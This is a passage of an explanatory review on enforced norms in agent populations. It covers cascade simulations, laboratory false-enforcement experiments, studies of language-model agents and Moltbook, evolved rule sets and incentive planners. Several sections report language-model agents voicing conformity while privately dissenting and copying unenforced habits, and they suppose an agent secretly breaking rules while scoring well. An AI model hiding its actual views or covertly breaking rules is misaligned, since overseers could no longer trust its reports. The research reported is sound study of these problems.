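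The simulation places 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are believers, who always comply with the norm. The rest are doubters, who privately oppose it with a conviction S that varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. P is the share of an agent's neighbours that enforce the norm, minus the share that enforce the opposite. The agents take turns to decide what to do:

1. A doubter complies if P > S.
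2. A doubter that complies also enforces the norm if P > S + K. Here K is the cost of enforcing, set at 0.125, which is equivalent to one neighbour in eight.
3. An agent that is acting on its real belief enforces that belief if S × W > K, where W is the share of its neighbours that act against it. Believers have an S of 1, so they enforce the norm when at least two of their neighbours break it.

The first two rules determine how doubters respond to pressure:

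| Neighbours enforcing the norm, minus those opposing it | Doubters that comply | Doubters that also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 of 8 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 of 8 | 100% | 99% |

Suppose three believers stand in a line among doubters. A doubter beside the middle believer has all three as neighbours, and there is about a two-thirds chance that its conviction is weak enough for it to start enforcing. If it does, a doubter beside one of the end believers also has three enforcing neighbours (two believers and the first doubter). The norm can spread across the whole grid this way. Once enough of their neighbours comply, the believers stop enforcing, but the doubters continue to enforce the norm on one another.

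Five believers among 995 doubters were enough to start such a cascade if the believers were close together and agents saw only their neighbours. Five believers scattered at random had no effect. If everyone could see everyone, five believers would produce a pressure of only 0.005, far too little to make any doubter enforce the norm. Believers then had to make up about a third of the population to start a cascade.

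Neighbourhoods also had to overlap for cascades to spread. Two agents that are two squares apart in the same row share three neighbours, who can pass the pressure on. When Centola and colleagues replaced more than about 1% of the links with links to random agents, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10% they stopped. Distant links give doubters a more accurate picture of how few agents support the norm. But they would not necessarily end a norm that had already spread, because universal enforcement is stable even when everyone can see everyone.

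Adding one diehard opponent for every believer did not stop the cascades. The norm did collapse when doubters gradually came to believe in it. These converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, and their convictions were too weak for them to enforce the norm for its own sake, so the pressure on the remaining doubters fell. In one run, two-thirds of the population soon stopped complying.

The equations don't include sincerity, so agents that enforce a norm under pressure for any other reason would behave the same way. The bonus for agreement in the Classifier Norm Model is one such reason, though that model's agents all learn from a public record instead of watching only their neighbours.

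### False enforcement in the laboratory

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) used experiments with students to test whether people enforce norms they reject. In the first experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two were identical, and the third contained vinegar. Each student first saw ratings from four simulated tasters, who praised one of the identical wines and rated the other even lower than the wine with vinegar. A fifth simulated taster later rated the two identical wines equally.

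Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 agreed that the second of two identical wines was worse than the first. Some of them may have believed they tasted a difference, since 11 others preferred the second. The students then graded one another's tasting ability. Those who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the other tasters when their grades were public, but above them when private.

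The second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text, supposedly by a Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A is 4 points, students gave it an average of 1.6 in private and 2.7 after seeing others praise it. Students who praised the text also favoured others who had praised it over a dissenter, and again did so more strongly in public.

A third experiment tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. Students read about someone who had praised the text in public and guessed what that person privately thought of it. Their average guess was 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also rated a critic of the text low on competence, and 6.3 if not.

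False enforcement probably has limits. The students lost nothing by giving a bad grade, and in a pilot study they refused to agree with tasters who praised the wine with vinegar in it. Observers may also be harder to fool outside the laboratory. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point out that people often suspect enforcers of hiding their own misbehaviour. They distinguish between giving an opinion when asked, as Willer and colleagues' students did, and criticising someone unprompted.

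### Private dissent among language-model agents

Language-model agents also hide disagreement, according to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (Yashwanth YS, August 2026). Yashwanth YS tested eight models on 100 scenarios, such as a company ordering its staff back to the office five days a week. Each scenario had 20 agents running the same model. The prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose the policy privately and four of them reasons to support it.

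The agents first gave their honest opinions in private, then held two rounds of group discussion. They then received a message from an open dissenter, who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way, and held two more rounds. The table shows how many private dissenters did not express opposition before that message, and how often the message raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points.

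| Model | Conformed | Conformed without prompts about fitting in | Opposition rose after one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

The agents also underestimated how much of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but after the discussion GPT-4o agents estimated 49% on average, and GPT-4o mini agents estimated 66%.

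In the main experiment, the prompts told dissenters to fit in and described signs that the others supported the policy. The third column shows the results without those instructions. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction itself, but the prompts still described who had endorsed the policy, and YS had designed those descriptions to put social pressure on dissenters.

The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. A program searched each statement for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable" and counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that politely avoided taking sides would count as conforming. In a check on GPT-4o mini, the program's labels matched those of human judges 82% of the time, and the judges found more conformity than the program did.

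Because YS assigned the agents' beliefs, the study measures whether models will voice an opinion given in a prompt, not whether they will defend a preference of their own. The agents also could not fine each other or take away rewards, so the silence after the dissenter spoke shows how stable conformity can be without costly punishment.

### Revealing private views

If agents conform only because they misread one another, telling them what the others think should help. YS tried two stronger messages from the dissenter. In one, the dissenter mentioned private conversations with several others who shared its concerns. In the other, it reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy. The table shows how often each message raised open opposition by more than 30 points.

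| Message | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Am I the only one?" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several others agree | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| Poll shows 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The poll was less effective than the mention of private conversations for three of the models. However, the poll was only one agent's claim, which the others could not check. A result published by a trusted system might be more persuasive.

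Accurate information about what others think is much less useful if agents really do punish dissent. Willer and colleagues argue that a norm based only on pluralistic ignorance collapses once somebody breaks it and goes unpunished. If the others punish that person, everyone else learns that the threat is real. Even if all ten agents knew that nobody likes walking around the field, the fines would still keep each of them from being the first to stop.

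### Committed minorities

A few agents that refuse to follow a convention can sometimes change it for everyone. Ashery and colleagues tested this in their naming game, where two agents each gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they don't. Once a whole group used one of two names, the researchers added agents that always chose the other and measured how many it took to convert the group. In the table, the favoured name is the one that groups running that model usually settled on by themselves.

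| Model | Group size | Needed to replace the favoured name | Needed to replace the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without outside pressure. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority needed to be about 25% of the group to change the norm. The models tested are old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones, but the variation suggests designers would have to measure the threshold for each model and each norm.

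A minority can succeed because agents remember only a few recent encounters. Suppose every ordinary agent follows the majority of its last five partners. If 5 of 24 agents are committed to the other name, an ordinary agent has about a 7% chance of having met at least three of them in its last five encounters. When that happens, the agent switches, which makes others more likely to switch. In a large population of such agents, a committed minority of about 17% would eventually convert everyone.

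Punishment makes it much harder for a minority to overturn a norm. In the naming game, a mismatch penalizes both agents equally, whereas fines can fall almost entirely on the dissenters. In the ten-agent group, agents benefit from giving up the walk only once six of them, a majority, have stopped fining the others. Skipping the walk themselves would not be enough, because the others obey to avoid fines rather than to copy the six. In Centola and colleagues' model, diehard opponents pushed others to disobey but still failed to stop the norm from spreading.

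### Public pledges

Reformers in China helped families abandon footbinding together by forming associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries founded the first association for their converts in 1874, and one established in Shanghai in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919.

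The promise about sons was crucial because it gave daughters with natural feet someone to marry. So a family needed only enough other members to provide partners for its children, not the agreement of the whole country. The same applies to norms A and B. When members meet at random, A needs 60% of the group to follow it, but even two agents do better with A if they deal only with each other.

Mackie argues that the speed of the change fits this explanation better than it fits gradual modernisation. But the reformers also publicised the harms of footbinding, and the new Nationalist government banned it in 1912, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the pledges. Villages in Senegal independently used the same method to abandon female genital cutting, which further supports the explanation. Mackie reports that the method succeeded in Malicounda and that other villages nearby then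 made their own pledges.

When agents punish dissent, pledges are the most promising of these methods because they can remove many punishers at once. If seven of the ten agents agreed to stop both walking and fining, each would save 2 points a round and lose 1.5 in fines from the other three. If those three also fined them for failing to punish, nine agents would have to join the pledge for each member to gain.

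The first agents to sign would still be in danger if the others punished them for it. For software agents, a trusted system could keep the signatures secret and put the pledge into effect only once enough agents had signed, so that none would have to dissent alone. The system would need to restrict which pledges it accepted, because rival shops' pricing agents could use it just as easily to agree on higher prices.

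## Testing whether an enforced norm benefits the group

Before designers help agents abandon a norm, they need to know whether the group would be better off without it. Enforcement alone doesn't show this, since agents can enforce a useless norm as reliably as a useful one. The table lists eight steps that together would answer the question. Researchers have used most of these steps, but in separate studies. The full procedure combines their methods and is not an established standard.

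| Step | Published example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name the group and the welfare measure | Pérolat and colleagues reported several measures side by side | In use |
| Compare with sanctions switched off | Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with and without punishment | In use |
| Compare with other norms the group could have had | Köster and colleagues compared fixed sets of taboos | Partly in use |
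| Repeat over many runs and report the spread | Vinitsky and colleagues plotted every run | In use |
| Break results down by subgroup and outsiders | Axtell and colleagues compared agents with different tags | Proposal for outsiders |
| Count enforcement cost | Alsobay and colleagues subtracted losses from punishment | In use |
| Measure whom sanctions hit | Herrmann and colleagues separated punishment of free riders from punishment of contributors | In use |
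| Introduce agents with a better norm | Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, but neither name was better | Proposal |

### An illustrative example

Suppose sixteen agents eat equal numbers of berries. Eight get 2 points for a red berry and eight get 2 points for a green one, and each agent gets 1 point for any other colour. The designer counts only these agents and measures their total reward. Each agent eats one berry a round if the whole field is one colour. A group that never settles on a colour harvests less and earns a total of 8 points a round.

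| Pattern | Each red-lover | Each green-lover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| All red | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| All green | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Red and green in turn | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 |

The blue norm passes the sanctions-off test because the group earns 8 points more under it than without coordination. But the group earns 8 points less than it would under red or green. A designer who ran only the sanctions-off test would keep the blue norm, which some groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' study settled on.

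Red and green earn the same total reward and differ only in who gains, so the designer needs another measure to choose between them. Alternating between the two colours would earn the same total, ignoring the time spent replanting, and would be best for the worst-off agents. A group might never discover that norm by itself, so designers should also compare norms that did not appear in their runs.

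### What to switch off

Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents with and without the bonus for agreement, but agents without it could still fire at one another, so the results show the effect of the bonus rather than of punishment itself. Disabling the beam would not isolate the norm's effect either, because agents also fire to reach a berry first, and the group might earn more simply because this fighting had stopped. Running all three versions (no beam, beam without the bonus, and beam with the bonus) would help to separate these effects.

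It also matters when sanctions are removed. Training a group without them from the start shows whether it needed them to learn its current behaviour, while removing them after training shows whether it still needs them. The two tests could give different results for a silly rule that helps agents learn to punish but becomes a burden once they know how.

Trained agents need time to notice that sanctions have stopped. In the group that walks around a field before eating, an agent that forgets the walk in one round out of 20 would take 20 rounds on average to skip it once and find that no fine follows. A shorter test might show no change in behaviour and wrongly suggest that the agents walk because they benefit from it.

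### Choosing other norms to compare

To compare norms fairly, a designer can impose each one on a new group and train every group for the same length of time. With the Classifier Norm Model, for example, the designer could train one group with classifiers that classify planting red as approved and another with classifiers that classify planting green as approved.

The berry game has only three colours, but most settings allow far more norms. If a norm can permit or forbid each of 20 behaviours, there are over a million possible norms. Even a clever search cannot be relied on to find the best one. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to find a norm that correctly separates good from bad examples of agents' behaviour, or the smallest revision that does so. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

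Small changes are a practical place to start. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes relaxing a norm, so that it allows more behaviour, from strengthening it, so that it allows less. A designer with 20 prohibitions could lift them one at a time, which takes only 20 comparisons and could reveal a needless one, such as a taboo on eating a harmless berry.

However, a designer who tests only small changes can miss a better norm. If the blue group were also allowed to plant red, it might end up with a mixed field and a smaller harvest than before. The designer would have to replace the blue norm completely to see the advantage of red.

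### Averages that hide bad outcomes

Suppose the designer trains 20 groups, and seven settle on red, seven on green and six on blue. Their average total is 21.6 points, close to the best possible 24, but no group earns 21.6, and the six blue groups earn only 16.

Averaging can hide unfairness in the same way. In 14 of the 20 runs, one half of the group earns twice as much as the other, yet red-lovers and green-lovers both average 1.35 points over all 20 runs. To detect this unfairness, the designer has to compare subgroups within each run before averaging across runs.

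Harmful norms that appear only occasionally are easy to miss. If one arises in 10% of runs, a designer who does 10 runs has a 35% chance of never seeing it, and one who does 20 has a 12% chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The 20 runs of the berry game by Vinitsky and colleagues were enough to reveal the blue norm but could have missed a rarer norm.

Useful subgroups to compare include agents with different preferences, visible labels or owners. Effects on outsiders need separate measures, such as the prices customers pay or how long pedestrians wait to cross a road.

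### Enforcement costs and targets

In the example, the blue norm is better than no coordination only if the group loses fewer than 8 points a round by enforcing it. Enforcement can also change which norm is best. If the group loses 9 points a round enforcing red and none enforcing blue, it earns 15 under red and 16 under blue.

Some of these costs appear in the agents' rewards automatically. In the berry game, an agent cannot move during the step in which it fires, so punishers lose time they could have spent eating. But if a language model checks every report of a violation, the cost of the computing time does not appear in the agents' rewards.

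Counting hits is a poor way to measure whom sanctions target, because some kinds of agent are more common than others. Vinitsky and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an agent of each colour was to be hit:

p(hit | colour) = p(colour | hit) × p(hit) / p(colour)

Suppose 60% of hits land on grey agents, most of which are free riders, but 80% of the agents within range are grey. A grey agent is then hit 0.75 times as often as the average agent, and the others are hit twice as often as average. Agents that plant are therefore more likely to be punished than those that don't, even though most hits land on grey agents. Several of the Qwen models similarly punished high contributors most.

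The designer also needs to know whether agents can avoid punishment by changing what they do. One test would be to show a classifier the same scene twice, changing only an agent's permanent label. If the classifier's prediction changes, the agents have learned to punish the label itself.

### Introducing a better norm

The last step is to add agents that follow a promising alternative and see whether it spreads. This test can fail for reasons unrelated to the norm's merits, as the berry example shows. In Vinitsky and colleagues' game, each colour grows faster in proportion to its share of the field, so its harvest rises with the square of that share. If red covers a share r of the field and blue covers the rest, the sixteen agents earn

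16 × [1.5r² + (1 − r)²]

where 1.5 is the average value of a red berry. The total falls from 16 points to 9.6 as red spreads to 40% of the field. It returns to 16 only when red covers 80%, then rises to 24. A designer who stopped the test at 40% would conclude that red was much worse than blue.

Punishment can also stop a better norm from spreading. In YS's experiments, a lone open dissenter rarely changed what a group of language-model agents was willing to say. The designer should also train a separate group that follows only the new norm. If that group earns 24 points while the newcomers in the blue group earn little and convert nobody, the blue norm is surviving because agents enforce it, not because it is better for them.

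A norm that does spread isn't necessarily better either. Ashery and colleagues' committed agents converted whole groups to a name worth no more than the old one. The test therefore measures how hard a norm is to change, and the designer still needs the direct comparison to decide whether to change it.

### Measuring whether agents can learn a norm

Testing how well agents follow norms is different from testing whether the norms are good, though the two are easily confused. NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues, measures whether a newcomer can learn and obey an unwritten norm. It uses 50 arbitrary norms from four families. The table shows how often two models succeeded.

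| What the norm restricts | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| How or when they may move | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| How they queue | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| Who may use a shared space | 11 | Fill seats from left to right | 30.3% | 48.5% |
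| All norms | 50 | – | 55.3% | 44.0% |

The newcomer writes down a guess about the norm, which it can revise during the 200-step learning phase but not during the test phase. Each test is set up so that an agent taking the shortest route without regard for the norm would break it.

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands, so it failed mostly by breaking norms. It did nearly as well in unfamiliar layouts, succeeding 51.3% of the time. People reached 88% on a sample of 25 norms, but that figure counts only the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the tests can be solved, not how well a typical person does.

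The models' guesses improved mainly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the agents kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. The models learned little from sanctions against other agents. Extra training helped only slightly, raising a small Qwen3 model's success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, and that model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

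None of these scores measures whether an agent should obey a norm. Seven of the 50 norms depend on an agent's social group, shown by its shirt colour. Under one, orange agents must leave by the left door, green agents by the bottom door and blue agents by the right. Another lets only one group at a time occupy a marked area. An agent that worked out such a rule and refused to follow it would score the same as one that never noticed it.

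Li and colleagues found that the other agents earned lower rewards when the newcomer ran on a weaker model. But weaker models also bumped into others more often, which could explain some of the loss. The comparison also varies the newcomer rather than the norm. To find out whether the norm benefits the community, the researchers would have to run the same community without it.

An agent that has learned a group's unwritten norm and can put it into words could still help with such a test. Designers need to know which norm the agents are enforcing before they can compare it with alternatives.

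### Corrections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, provides evidence from outside controlled experiments. Several studies examined how its agents responded to risky or unwelcome posts in the first weeks after it opened in late January 2026.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. Manik and Wang classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action because the posts contained words such as "run" or "must". These posts drew more replies with warnings such as "unsafe" or "risky" than other posts did. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating one another without central control. But their word list also includes "use" and "should", so many of the posts may have been harmless. They also could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction, or decided not to because of a warning.

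Agents also objected to spam. In February, automated posts that created a digital token flooded the site, with more than 356,000 in a single day. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to such tokens, and classified 305 as complaints. Some came from communities that the spam had not reached. The researchers interpret the complaints as agents enforcing a norm across communities. However, their data contain roughly 2,000 spam posts for each of these complaints, and the researchers did not show that complaining reduced the spam.

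Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, doubt that Moltbook works as a community. In their larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. A classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the replies it examined. Agents almost never used downvotes, and the ten accounts that posted the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Agents clearly did object, so the disagreement is mainly about whether their objections had any effect.

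Changes to the platform's rules had clearer effects. When Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as suggestions to upvote good posts. A designer who saw better behaviour on such a platform could therefore mistake the effect of a new limit for that of a norm.

### Why visible correction does not show benefit

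Authors on Moltbook rarely respond to criticism. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar human communities on Reddit. Authors whose posts were challenged returned to the discussion 1.2% of the time on Moltbook and 40.9% of the time on Reddit. Only 4 of 1,005 challenges on Moltbook led the author to return and substantively address the problem.

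The agents may not have seen the criticism. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied whether models could see a challenge to something they had posted. GPT-5.4 showed signs of correcting or clarifying its post 41% of the time when it could see the challenge and 8% of the time when it couldn't. Showing it a comment of the same length on a related topic that didn't challenge the post made almost no difference. Platform design therefore explains much of the gap, though not necessarily all of it.

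Other feedback also seems to have had little influence. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents ignored community feedback and hardly adapted to those they interacted with. Feng and colleagues found that popular agents published most of their posts after their most upvoted one, but this is weak evidence that agents learn from approval, because the same pattern would appear if an agent's most upvoted post happened to come early.

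Some visible norms may also come from people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimates that the share of agents acting autonomously ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% at different times. An agent's warning about unsafe commands may therefore reflect its owner's instructions rather than something it learned from other agents.

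The site has also changed since these studies. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in a sample from June to September, up from 6% in the early period. A norm that appears widespread in such a sample could be the habit of a few busy accounts.

A correction that changes behaviour may not benefit anyone. Suppose one agent posts a command and another replies that it is unsafe. The warning could prevent a serious loss if the command would have deleted other agents' files, or stop agents from fixing a fault if the command was a useful repair, and the exchange would look like successful enforcement in either case.

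Even if a post's author doesn't reply to a warning, the warning may have protected other readers. Comparing posts with and without warnings wouldn't show whether warnings work, because the most dangerous posts probably attract the most warnings. For a better test, researchers could post both safe and unsafe commands in a closed copy of the platform and hide the warnings from a random half of the agents. They could then count how many agents in each half ran each command, and compare the damage the warnings prevented with the useful work they discouraged.

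## Choosing the rules and penalties from outside

Designers who find that a norm is harmful need not wait for the agents to discover a better one. They can have a program search for rules that score well, let the agents vote on rules, or hand the decision to an institution that the agents consult. A designer who takes the first route is looking for the rules and penalties r that maximise

W(r, a(r))

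where a(r) is how the agents behave once they have learned to live under r, and W is the chosen measure of group welfare. The Classifier Norm Model contains no W. Adding one would tie enforcement to welfare, but the result would only be as good as the measure. Designers also can't usually calculate a(r), so they have to run the agents and see.

### Searching for rules or voting on them

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared choosing rules by search with choosing them by vote. Groups of six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played in one of three environments. In a gridworld, they gathered materials for building projects and could attack or rob one another. In a public goods game, they divided 10 tokens a round between themselves and a pot, and could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another player. In a market, they traded goods to complete private shopping lists.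 Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent with the worst record.

Some groups had no rules. In others, each agent could propose up to two changes to the rules every ten turns, and a majority vote decided. A third set of groups received their rules, or "constitution", from an evolutionary search. A language model wrote variations on a list of rules. The search tested each variation on simulated agents and built on the variations that scored best. After 30 rounds, the researchers fixed the rules and imposed them on new groups.

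The search maximised a stability score:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive, and C is conflict, each between 0 and 1. The table shows the average over ten groups of each kind.

| Environment | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

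The differences in trading were not significant, perhaps because a good trade depends on what the particular partner wants.

The evolved constitution for the public goods game had three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, announce that you will, and spend 1 token punishing a player who gave less. If everyone else follows these rules, a free rider in a group of six gains 7.5 tokens by not contributing and loses 15 to punishment.

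None of the 30 voting groups proposed that agents pay to punish one another, but 29 adopted some kind of penalty, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. They wrote as though the simulation would impose these penalties, which it never did. The voters therefore seem to have been willing to punish but mistaken about who would do it, although Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The search also produced a rule for costly punishment only in the public goods game, the one environment with an action designed for it.

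The comparison also favoured the search, because its prompt included the scoring formula and it could try out many constitutions in advance. The voters had to change their rules mid-game. The researchers had also switched off the debate stage, so the experiment provides little evidence about what rules agents might agree on after discussion.

### When the measure is wrong

The search found its public goods rules using a pot that grew by half. The researchers then applied the same rules to a pot that stayed the same size and to one that shrank by a quarter.

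| Pot multiplied by | Score, no rules | Score, voted rules | Score, evolved rules | Tokens each per round if all contribute | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 7.5 | 10 |

When the pot shrank, the evolved rules went from best to worst, because agents kept contributing when they would have earned more by keeping their tokens. The fines are large enough to keep them contributing, because a lone free rider among six agents gains 8.75 tokens but loses 15 in fines. The voters knew the multiplier and adopted rules that suited it better.

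When the multiplier fell, agents that contributed everything earned half as much as before, yet the evolved rules' score, P, rose slightly. P compares the agents' wealth with what they would have if everyone contributed everything, so full contribution gets the same P however little it earns. P still ranks rules correctly within a single game, but a designer who monitored only the evolved rules' P would have noticed nothing wrong.

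The rest of the score added little. Survival could not vary, because the simulation removed the same number of agents whatever they did. Conflict was zero in every public goods run, which would mean that nobody punished anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the results for a multiplier of 1, where contributions don't change the group's total wealth, yet groups without rules ended up about 13% poorer than groups with the evolved rules. Either the conflict measure missed some punishment or tokens were lost in another way, and part of the evolved rules' advantage may come from preventing that loss.

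### Systems that learn to set incentives

A learned incentive designer, or planner, sets rewards and penalties for other agents and adjusts them based on the results. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In one of its examples, a planner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation had spread and the rewards had become expensive.

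Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early example, Democratic AI, in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four people contributed to a shared fund, and an AI planner decided how to divide the proceeds. In some games, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three as few as 2 each. Training the planner on real people would have taken too long, so the researchers built neural networks that imitated how people had played and voted, and trained the planner to win their votes.

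The planner learned to pay players according to the fraction of their own money they had contributed. Someone who gave both of their 2 coins received as much as someone who gave all 10. The planner also withheld money from players who gave a small fraction, which pushed people to contribute at least half. When new players voted, they preferred this scheme to several the researchers had devised and to the schemes of people who acted as planner. However, votes measure popularity rather than welfare, and three poorer players can always outvote a richer one.

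Agents keep learning while the planner does, so their behaviour may have changed by the time the planner has adjusted to it. One remedy is to let agents adapt fully to each scheme before the planner revises it. Stability also helped in *LLM Economist* (2025), where a language model set taxes for simulated workers and reached 84.9% of a benchmark level of welfare. That figure fell by 21.9 points when the model was no longer told to keep a tax schedule that worked, and by 7 points when it was no longer told to explore new ones.

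Planners also can't see what agents want or how skilled they are. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that infers these traits from past behaviour, then trains on a learned simulation of the group. It maximises the sum of the agents' rewards and outperformed earlier methods at setting taxes, coordinating teams and choosing where to put a facility. In the berry game, a planner like this might infer which agents prefer red berries from what they eat. The method assumes that these traits never change.

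Two methods learn from earlier rounds in other ways. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner sets new incentives each season using noisy records of previous seasons. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) ranks past episodes by how well the group coped with disruption, then infers rewards that would encourage the better behaviour. Groups with these rewards collapsed less often. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the incentives that maximise cooperation can differ from those that maximise welfare, so a planner that aims only for more cooperation could still punish too much.

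### Institutions that decide what is punishable

An institution can announce which behaviour is punishable and leave the punishing to the agents. In *Building AI for the democratic matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call such a body a classification institution. Courts and legislatures are examples. If people expect one another to follow its rulings, a group can change a rule, such as by requiring drivers to wear seat belts, without losing the habit of enforcement. The ten agents that walk around their field have no such institution to release them all from the rule at once.

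For AI agents, the essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", which would work roughly as follows:

1. A democratic procedure, rather than an AI company, selects the members, who might form a citizens' assembly or a panel of experts.
2. The members write down the standards that agents should meet.
3. They compile examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which developers can use to train agents.
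4. An agent that meets an unclear case can query the institution and receive a human jury's ruling or a prediction of it.

Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official urges it to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could run an institution whose standards require members' agents to ignore such pressure. If the official instead alleged unfair labour practices, the agent might need to check whether a court had confirmed the allegation.

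Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to have both normative competence and normative compliance. Competence is the ability to work out what a community punishes and still achieve one's goals, measured by how close an agent's reward comes to that of an agent that already knows the norms. Compliance means obeying even when nobody would notice a violation, measured by the number of excess punishable actions the agent takes. An agent that earned 95 points where a fully informed one would earn 100 would be quite competent, even if it had secretly broken ten rules.

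A small experiment supports part of this proposal. In *Altared Environments*, 16 agents played a version of the berry game with an "altar" in the middle of the field that displayed a red berry. An agent that stepped on the altar remembered the colour. Agents gained 10 points for hitting an agent that had not planted red and lost 10 for hitting one that had. The target lost 10 either way. Other groups had the same payoffs but no altar.

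Both kinds of group filled more than 95% of the field with red. The groups with the altar earned more, even excluding the punishers' gains and losses, and kept punishing free riders after the groups without it had largely stopped. But the designers chose the colour and rewarded agents for enforcing it. The altar never changed, so the experiment did not test the main advantage of an institution. Switching the altar and the matching payoffs to green after training would test it.

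### Agents that misread norms

Current language models may not be competent enough to manage without such institutions. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model join two other agents in answering exam questions. The two agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and otherwise replied "No response." A newcomer that had only its memory of past debates to help it rarely learned the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. Adding a component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule helped, but results varied widely between rules and models.

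The researchers then gave the established agents harmless habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer concluded that all four were compulsory. Models that were better at following the real rule also copied more of the habits.

Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a greater downside. To test whether models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models kept copying. With the best model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. If agents like these also punished one another, they could turn a few members' habits into enforced norms.

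The test was hard because refusals came without a reason and the established agents never broke the rule. An institution could supply the missing information, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in NormGym once it knew the rule. Agents would still have to know which institution to trust. The agents in *Normative Modules* learned this from their neighbours' criticism, and they also learned to disobey an institution that the others ignored.

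### Building values into agents

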